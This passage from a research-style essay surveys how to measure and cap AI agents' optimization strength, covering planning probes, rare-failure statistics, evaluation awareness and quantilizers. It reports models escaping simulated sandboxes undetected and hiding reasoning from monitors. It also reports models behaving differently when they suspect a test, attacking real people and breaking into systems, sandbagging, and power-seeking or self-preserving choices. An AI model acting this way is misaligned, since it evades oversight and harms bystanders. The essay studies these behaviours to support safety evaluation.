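Later studies of open models disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in all 23 models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme in three model families, more clearly in larger models, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The two results may be compatible, because steering shows that a model can follow a rhyme added from outside, while patching tests whether it depends on the rhyme it stored itself.

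*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, which requires the stored word to cause both its own appearance and the earlier words that prepare for it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. By that standard, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones rarely plan far ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that such planning increases with model size in the Qwen-3 family.

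### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioral tests with probing. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. It saw a whole grid as text and chose one move at a time toward a goal square. The researchers used five grid sizes and six obstacle densities, from open floor (0) to a maze with no loops (1). For each combination they made ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. These are the shares of its moves that were optimal:

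| Grid size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Obstacle density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a quirk of the layout.

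Some grids also had a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. These detours look more like weak pursuit of something else than like errors, but a score based only on reaching the goal would count them as errors.

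The researchers then probed the activations just before and just after the model's reasoning. From the activations before reasoning, a two-layer probe could identify what was in a given square about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded map showed few details of the walls, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids.

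The decoded map offers a way to separate ability from effort, because if the agent has a wrong idea of where the goal is, a wrong move may be its best attempt. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. This probably overstates how many errors the map explains, because there are only four moves and often two are equally good, so a wrong move will fairly often fit an imprecise map by luck. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the true grid (87%) slightly better than the decoded map (82.5%).

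The accuracy of the map recovered by the probes fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. A probe for the agent's plan predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the activations before reasoning, but it still got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. An evaluator who checked only after reasoning would therefore find a shorter plan, though the rest of the plan may have moved into the written reasoning, which the agent can still read.

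The researchers replaced the agent's activations for the grid text with activations from a grid that had a different best move. Doing this one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while doing it in all layers at once always did. But replacing the activations in every layer is close to giving the agent a different grid, so this doesn't show where the map or the plan is, or that the agent acts on what the probes found.

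### Do the internals give a number?

None of these experiments set out to measure optimization strength, but several of the quantities they involve could serve as a measure.

Look-ahead depth is the most obvious measure. The Sokoban network plans about 50 steps ahead and the chess network up to seven moves, but a Sokoban step and a chess move aren't comparable units. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on language models' activations ranked the right token in their top five more than half the time for only the next two steps of written reasoning. The probes predicted tokens further ahead only on tasks with a regular pattern.

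Depth also depends on training. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on problems that required a fixed number of steps within one pass. The models managed more steps than earlier work had suggested, but far fewer than the 15 or more that even small models can learn if their training includes easier problems. Depth is also a poor measure of strength when the best action is one step away, as in the supplier example, where the maximizer needs to look only one purchase ahead.

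The number of options compared is closer to what an evaluator wants. If an agent draws eight options at random from the baseline and takes the best, the best-of-$n$ bound limits its departure from the baseline to $\ln 8-7/8=1.20$ nats, or 1.74 bits. But trained agents don't draw their options at random. Leela's search program spends most of its time on moves that the network already favors, so even a short list may consist of excellent moves. Nobody has yet counted the options that a network compares internally, and Cruz's evidence shows only that there is more than one.

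Reasoning tokens and computing time are easy to measure, but they track the difficulty of the task at least as well as they track how hard the agent optimizes. The grid-world researchers used the model's "low" reasoning setting because the model couldn't finish reasoning about the hardest grids even with 10,000 tokens. In other trials, where fog hid part of the grid, the model still backtracked needlessly and ran into walls on the "high" setting.

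An agent trained to play Sokoban shows both the appeal and the weakness of measuring computation. Six extra thinking steps let it solve 4.7% more levels, and 16 steps helped slightly less. As training went on, thinking time helped more on hard levels but less on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels. The agent also gained computation by sometimes walking in circles before touching a box, which a cap on computation per move would not have stopped. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of this early circling.

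### Strong play without search

Chess is the hardest case for all these measures. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. The table compares it with other engines in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles.

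| Engine | Separate search program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, position-scoring network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

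Search adds more than 400 points to each of Leela's two networks, but one of those networks solved slightly more puzzles without search than AlphaZero did with it.

Ruoss and colleagues' "without search" program still compares options, although it looks only one move ahead. Its network scores each legal move separately, about 30 per position, and the program plays the move with the highest score. Leela's move-choosing network picks a move in one pass and had almost the same tournament rating, but Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in that kind of network. These results show that an agent can play very well without a search program, but they can't rule out something like search inside the network.

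Most of the computation happened before the first game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Ruoss and colleagues' method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, and Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor to label the positions. An evaluator who measured only the computation per move would miss all of this earlier computation. The program that looks up the best supplier in a stored list is the extreme case, since it scores 3 bits without comparing any suppliers.

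### Search without strength

An agent can also search every option and still optimize weakly. Suppose a program reads all eight suppliers' offers, ranks them correctly and then follows a rule against using the top two. It always saves 5 units and scores only 0.32 bits on Garrabrant's measure.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found something similar in Leela's network. They applied the network's final output step to each earlier layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Its playing strength rose from a rating of 609 at the first layer to 2268 at the last, while policy entropy stayed about the same.

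In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer found the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and patching gave similar patterns in both sets. But 87% of the right moves began lines that sacrificed material, and the last layers shifted toward safer play. The network's training does not easily explain these errors, because Leela's search program, which supplies the training targets, preferred the right move in 99.4% of these puzzles.

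Sandmann and colleagues then counteracted the network's preference for safety by adding one fixed direction to the activations of a late layer. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The network had already been doing the search, and this small change was enough for the result to determine its output.

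## Judging whether test results can show that a deployed agent stays weak

An evaluator who calls an agent weak is making a claim about every goal of concern and every situation the agent will meet in use. In the notation for scoring a policy $\pi$ against a baseline $b$, the claim is

$$\mathrm{OP}(b_s,\pi_s,u)\le L\qquad\text{for every }u\in\mathcal U\text{ and every }s\in S.$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of goals of concern, $S$ is the set of situations the agent will meet, and $L$ is the limit in bits. A situation includes everything the agent has to work with, such as its instructions, tools and memory. The agent's policy in situation $s$ is $\pi_s$.

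A test record covers only some of the goals, a sample of the situations and a limited number of runs in each, so the claim that the agent stays weak can remain open no matter how many scores fall below $L$. A single reliable score above $L$ disproves it.

### Scores that are only minimums

To show that a deployed agent stays weak, an evaluator needs an upper bound $L$ on how strongly it optimizes, but most methods give only a lower bound. A search for the goal that best predicts an agent's choices may miss one that predicts them better. A probe may find no planning because it was applied to the wrong layer, and an agent can lower its score on any behavioral test by deliberately underperforming.

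The evaluator's choice of variables can also lower a score. Suppose the evaluator records only whether each of the maximizer's purchases saved at least 4 units. Four suppliers meet that threshold, so the best prediction gives the maximizer's actual choice a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/8 for a random guess. The maximizer's MEG is then 1 bit, but it would be 3 bits if the evaluator had recorded the exact savings. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this effect and conclude that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

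The agent's KL divergence from a weak reference policy does give a maximum for every goal, but it also produces false alarms, as when the habit agent fails a 2-bit limit. These false alarms seem acceptable when a missed strong optimizer could do serious damage. However, the maximum holds only in situations where someone has calculated it.

### Rare failures

Suppose an agent exceeds the limit in a share $p$ of its tasks, and an evaluator runs $n$ independent trials on tasks of the same kind. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

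$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures in use. For a system that does ten million tasks a day, a rate of 0.03% means up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. Even that may not be enough for the most widely used systems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure rate still produces many failures.

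The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. One option is any outcome above a set number of bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Luck can produce such outcomes, because a random agent reaches $k$ bits or more with a probability of up to $2^{-k}$. With a threshold of 10 bits and ten million tasks a day, luck alone could cause nearly 10,000 alarms a day. With a threshold of 40 bits, luck could cause about one alarm every 300 years, but the test would miss outcomes between 10 and 40 bits.

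Running each prompt only a few times can miss much of what a model might do. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

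Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of finding such events with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the altered model $q$, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the altered model counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording says little about another.

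To use this method for optimization strength, an evaluator would need an altered version of the agent that optimizes harder in the same ways the original occasionally does. If the evaluator creates that version from known examples of strong optimization, the estimate will probably miss other kinds.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that a test never produced. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's output shows the behavior in question. Then they look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries $n$ increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they find that roughly

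$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has one chance in 9 million of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 10,000 has one chance in 3,000. The natural logarithm of that chance has halved, from about −16 to −8. By the formula, it halves again each time the number of queries grows another hundredfold, so the riskiest query in a million has about one chance in 55. A test of 10,000 queries could easily produce no failures even if a million queries would include some that regularly cause them.

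Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under up to 90,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had raised the probability above one half, which is where evaluators most need a forecast.

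These are good results for such small tests, but no simulated deployment was more than a thousand times the size of the test. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does over a long task.

A developer can also search its records for past failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe.

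Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is more than 2,500 times higher because most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. A failure rate therefore means little unless the evaluator says which tasks it covers.

### New situations

All these estimates become unreliable when the tasks change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that rare failures can become much more common when inputs change, whether because users attack the model's safeguards or because the model learned the wrong goal.

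The scores can also change. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations the agent actually reaches. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move can take them to different parts of the environment.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could predict, under favorable assumptions, about an agent's behavior after its environment changes. They assume the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent, a property they call grounding. The observer can see the agent's utility and has data on what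 follows from each decision.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, B always worked and A worked half the time. Among the rest, each treatment worked for one patient in three. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though B looks like the obvious prediction. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond once a drug has changed their blood pressure. An internal model that fits all the records could predict that B will help four in five patients and A only one in five. Another that fits equally well predicts that A will help four in five and B only two in five, and the observer can't tell which model the AI has learned.

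Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after a known change. When outcomes are simply good or bad and the agent has no further information about the case, the condition for ruling out A in favor of B is

$$P_B(z,\text{good})+P_A(z,\text{bad})>1,$$

where $z$ is the state that the change imposes. The first term is how often $z$ occurred together with a good result under B, and the second is how often it occurred together with a bad result under A. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.2, far short of 1. Neither term can be larger than the share of cases in which $z$ occurred. So if the decision doesn't affect $z$, the observer can rule something out only if $z$ was already present in more than half of the records. Few changes that worry a safety evaluator would meet that condition.

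The observer is worse off if the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how. Another theorem proves that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain.

Realistic assumptions weaken the predictions further. The paper measures how strongly the agent must prefer B to A on a scale from −1 to 1, and the observer can rule out A only if the lowest possible value is above 0. In the example, the lowest possible value is −0.4. It drops to −0.55 if the agent's model may be slightly wrong, and to −0.64 if the agent pursues a closely related goal instead of the one the observer sees. If the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related, it drops to −1, so the records are no help.

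The theorem also assumes that the agent is a perfect maximizer. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out A only when B is better by some margin, so a weak optimizer is harder to predict by this standard than a strong one.

These results limit what an observer can infer from behavior in the original environment, but an evaluator can still test the agent in other environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from experiments on some of the affected variables narrows the range of possible behavior. Knowledge of the environment's causal structure can narrow it too. An evaluator can also easily add extreme options to a test, such as the ninth supplier with savings of 70, but only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

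### Small choices that add up

A low score per choice can become a high score over a long deployment. For example, an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the slightly better one 68% of the time has a strength of 0.1 bits per choice. KL divergence adds up over independent choices, so a thousand of them make 100 bits. Someone choosing by coin flip would match that result in fewer than one in $10^{30}$ runs of a thousand choices.

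To stay below 10 bits in total, the agent could use only 0.01 bits per choice, which means picking the better option about 56% of the time. An agent that weak would hardly be useful for long tasks.

Strength this slight is also hard to detect. A test of 1,000 purchases can't reliably distinguish an agent that saves an average of 3.64 units from one that chooses at random and saves an average of 3.5. The difference is about 0.003 bits per purchase, but over a million purchases in deployment it adds up to roughly 2,900 bits.

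A million small choices by an agent might together cause harm if they all move money or access toward the same place, even if each one looks ordinary. Getting slightly better prices on a million unrelated purchases probably wouldn't hurt anyone.

What the agent keeps between attempts also matters. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent from a prepared state at each step. Suppose an evaluator tests each of four steps ten times, and the agent fails every time. The evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task once deployed.

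The forty failures can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four steps in a row, which at that rate happens about once in 16,600 runs. This record then supports up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports only 10, because the agent needs only four successes in total. Its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

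Copies of an agent raise a similar problem, because they may not fail independently. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor decides whether every step in a series succeeds or fails. If the factor is present 1% of the time, testing any single step would show a 1% success rate. Two independent steps would both succeed once in 10,000 tries, but two steps that share this factor both succeed once in 100. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that makes one of them optimize hard may well do the same to the others.

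Users can also add strength from outside. Someone who asks for a thousand drafts and keeps the best can move the result away from the agent's own policy by up to 8.5 bits, according to the best-of-$n$ bound. A test that scores single drafts would not detect this.

An evaluator can narrow this gap by setting the limit for a whole deployment, scoring total outcomes, and including any selection by users in the test. The developer can also cap the number of attempts and erase the agent's progress between them. These precautions make the agent less useful, and a cap on one account doesn't help if a user can open several.

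### Changes after testing

A deployed agent may change after the evaluator tests it. A developer may give it new tools or retrain it, and the agent may save notes to its memory about what worked. Any of these changes can remove a weakness that came from low ability.

The results in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* depend on its transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of success at each step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, regardless of what has happened before. That history includes the contents of the agent's memory and the state of the software around it. Testing from prepared states doesn't check this assumption. If an agent writes down a working password on Monday, its chance of getting through the same step on Tuesday could be close to 100%, whatever its chance was in the test.

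How to test a deployed agent depends on how the agent changes. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that process their memory by a fixed rule from systems whose rules change with their past activity. They propose the distinction as a way to recognize agency, but it is also useful for testing. If the rule is fixed, an evaluator can learn about later behavior by repeating the tests with realistic memories loaded. If the rule changes, the agent may no longer follow the policy that was tested, so the evaluator has to test again after each change.

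Developers can freeze a model's weights and retest it whenever its tools change, but they can't retest it after every note it writes, so they also have to monitor it during use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability that any real query elicits a given behavior, which would warn developers before the behavior appeared. Because the data comes from actual use, the forecast suffers less when users start asking for different things.

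However, monitoring is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

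A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some figures from a test in which the institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

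Reading a model's reasoning may help less than it used to. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much work without writing it down could also compare many options without leaving a trace.

### Agents that recognize tests

Test results support a claim about a deployed agent only if the agent would behave the same way in testing and in deployment. In 96% of runs in the institute's pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

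Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure how much awareness of a test shaped what the model did, not just whether the model considered that it might be in one. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice. For three other recent Claude models, the figures were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

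Cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the size or even the direction of the effect. Evaluators need this information because test results would still be useful if awareness changed only the model's tone, but would be weak evidence of its strength in use if awareness made it stop searching for better options.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without failing, but mentions in 96% of them that it might be in a test. If the evaluator discards those runs, only 40 remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate under the 3/n rule rises from 0.3% to 7.5%. That limit is pessimistic because many of the discarded runs were probably informative, but it could also be too low, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

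The uncertainty has already led to a disagreement about real models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A clean test record would fit either explanation.

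A model that thinks it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. During one of the institute's security evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

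That advice seems right, and it makes weak optimization in a test less conclusive than excessive optimization. An agent that optimizes too hard has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time, but one that stays weak may have done so because it believed someone was watching.

More realistic tests would narrow the gap between testing and deployment. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often than in the open-source framework it was based on. It also ran tasks summarized from its staff's real use of Claude Code in this environment, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. The institute still lists models' awareness of testing and the small number of scenarios among the limits of its results. Tests may also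 have to keep getting more realistic as models get better at spotting signs that a test is artificial.

Evaluators could also aim for what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. To check, they could run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores. If they have access to the activations, they could also suppress whatever represents the model's belief that it is being tested and see whether the agent begins to optimize harder. Finding no difference would be encouraging, though a model might hold the belief in a form that the suppression doesn't affect.

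### Claims that tests can support

Tests are better suited to narrower claims, such as that a new version of an agent optimizes harder than the old one on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose the old version saved an average of 5.0 units over 1,000 purchases, and the new version saves 5.4 on the same lists of suppliers. If savings have a standard deviation of about 2 units across purchases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 units, so the 0.4-unit rise is more than four standard errors. An imperfect baseline matters less here because both versions are compared with the same one.

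For the comparison to be fair, both versions need the same tools, time and computing power, and the evaluator should keep the tasks out of the training data. A rise is a reason to investigate, whether it comes from greater ability or greater effort. A fall is harder to interpret, since the new version may just be better at recognizing the tests.

An evaluator can also make a claim about a failure rate if the claim specifies the agent and the tasks. For example, if a random sample of 10,000 tasks from last month's records contains no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that this version of the agent, with these tools and memory settings, exceeded the limit in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 tasks that month. Scoring the original runs instead of repeating the tasks mostly avoids the problem of test awareness, because the agent was doing real work at the time. The claim still depends on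 the scoring method detecting failures, and it doesn't extend to next month if the agent or its work has changed.

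## Limiting optimization by design and checking the limit instead

Tests cover only a sample of situations, but a rule in the software that runs an agent applies in every situation. If that software allows only four proposals per purchase, a checker can read the code and know that the limit holds on tasks nobody tested. This helps only if the checker can inspect the part that enforces the limit and the limit restricts the behavior that could do damage.

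### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximize. Her abstract gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. The abstract appears in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution $b$, such as the actions a careful human buyer might take. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability and picks at random from what is left:

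$$\pi_q(a)=\begin{cases} b(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(An action on the borderline keeps only the part of its probability that fits.) Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be some harm that the utility function leaves out. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

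Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base, and nobody has to know what the harm is. The top-two agent is a quantilizer with a uniform base and $q=1/4$, so it can do at most four times as much expected harm as the random agent. Its KL divergence from the base is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The other values of $q$ show what each increase in risk buys:

| $q$ | Suppliers kept | Expected savings | Largest harm factor | Bits from the base |
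|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Best four | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Best two | 6.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/8 | Best one | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The first doubling of the harm factor adds 2 units of savings, and the last adds only half a unit. The difference between a quantilizer and a maximizer grows with the number of options. Suppose there are a million suppliers and the one offering the highest savings is a fraud. Random choice picks it about once in a million purchases and a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ picks it about once in 10,000, but a maximizer picks it every time.

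No other policy with the same guarantee earns more than a quantilizer. The harm might come entirely from one unknown action, so a policy can guarantee a factor of $1/q$ only if it keeps every action's probability at or below $b(a)/q$. A quantilizer earns the most within that limit because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

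### The base has to be safe

The guarantee is relative to the behavior the quantilizer imitates. If 5% of the company's past purchases were fraudulent, a quantilizer with $q=1/4$ that imitates them could commit fraud 20% of the time.

The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a base made from the behavior of the people who wrote the goal. They may forget to list some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so harms missing from the goal should be rare in the base. This is plausible for purchasing but less so for tasks people have never done.

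In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state the guarantee in terms of errors in the goal. If the utility function overrates actions by at most $c$ on average under the base, a quantilizer overrates its own choices by at most $c/q$. An operator who can tolerate an error of $r$ should therefore set $q=c/r$. With an average error of 0.1 units and a tolerance of 1 unit, $q$ is 10%. They doubt that anyone would know these numbers and ask where a trusted distribution would come from. They also point out that raising the tolerance seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

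A uniform base distribution is rarely safe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that incentives to seek power arise under many decision procedures, not only optimal ones. Choosing less than optimally therefore doesn't by itself stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. A base distribution drawn from human behavior can help, because if careful people almost never resist correction, a quantilizer based on them will seldom resist it either.

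The factor also depends on how much the agent chooses at once. Suppose it makes ten purchases and quantilizes each one separately with $q=1/4$. If the harm from each purchase adds up, the total is still at most four times that of the base. But if the harm requires one particular combination of ten choices, that combination can be $4^{10}$ (about a million) times as likely as before. Quantilizing over complete ten-purchase plans restores the factor of 4, but limits the agent to 2 bits of optimization across all ten purchases.

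Demski and Garrabrant raise the further problem that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it improves itself or builds other agents. Suppose its task is to write purchasing software. A program that maximizes savings will usually rank above one that limits its optimization, so maximizers will be common in the top fraction. With $q=1\%$, the quantilizer could produce a program that one engineer in a thousand would write as often as one time in ten. A checker who approves the first agent would also have to check everything it builds.

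### Samplers and caps that a checker can read

A quantilizer is easy to check if the sampling happens in ordinary code outside the model. For example, a program could ask the model for 100 proposals, rank them, keep the best 25 and pick one of those at random. On average, $100\,b(a)$ of the proposals will be action $a$, and each proposal has at most a 1-in-25 chance of selection, so the chance of ending up with $a$ is at most $4\,b(a)$, the same guarantee as for $q=1/4$. This bound holds for any ranking, even one that favors the most harmful proposals. The checker has to confirm that the two counts are right, that the random number generator works and that the model has no other route to the outside world.

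Training a model to behave like a quantilizer gives up this advantage. The checker can't read $q$ in the model's weights. It could only estimate from the model's choices whether the model picks at random, which brings back all the problems of testing.

A cap on samples is simpler still. Best-of-$n$ sampling keeps one proposal out of $n$, so by the same argument it makes no action more than $n$ times as likely as the model would. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a softer version, which picks among the $N$ samples with a softmax instead of always taking the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

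$$\ln N-\ln\bigl(1+(N-1)\,e^{-\beta U_{\max}}\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the softmax and $U_{\max}$ limits the size of the scores. At $\beta=0$ this is zero, and it never exceeds $\ln N$. A developer who allows 16 samples can therefore promise at most 4 bits of departure for each selection, whatever the scores reward.

Both limits restrict only the selection added at run time, not the optimization already stored in the weights. If the model always proposes the supplier that saves 7, a cap of one sample still leaves it at 3 bits of optimization for saving money. A limit on computing time has the same weakness, since a trained chess network can play at grandmaster level without a separate search program. Developers can't use such caps to make a strong model weak, but the caps do stop users or surrounding software from strengthening a model that evaluators already consider weak.

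### Short-horizon training with approval

Another design changes what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick early and profit from it at the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Each action $a$ in situation $s$ earns only

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

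where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's rating of how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

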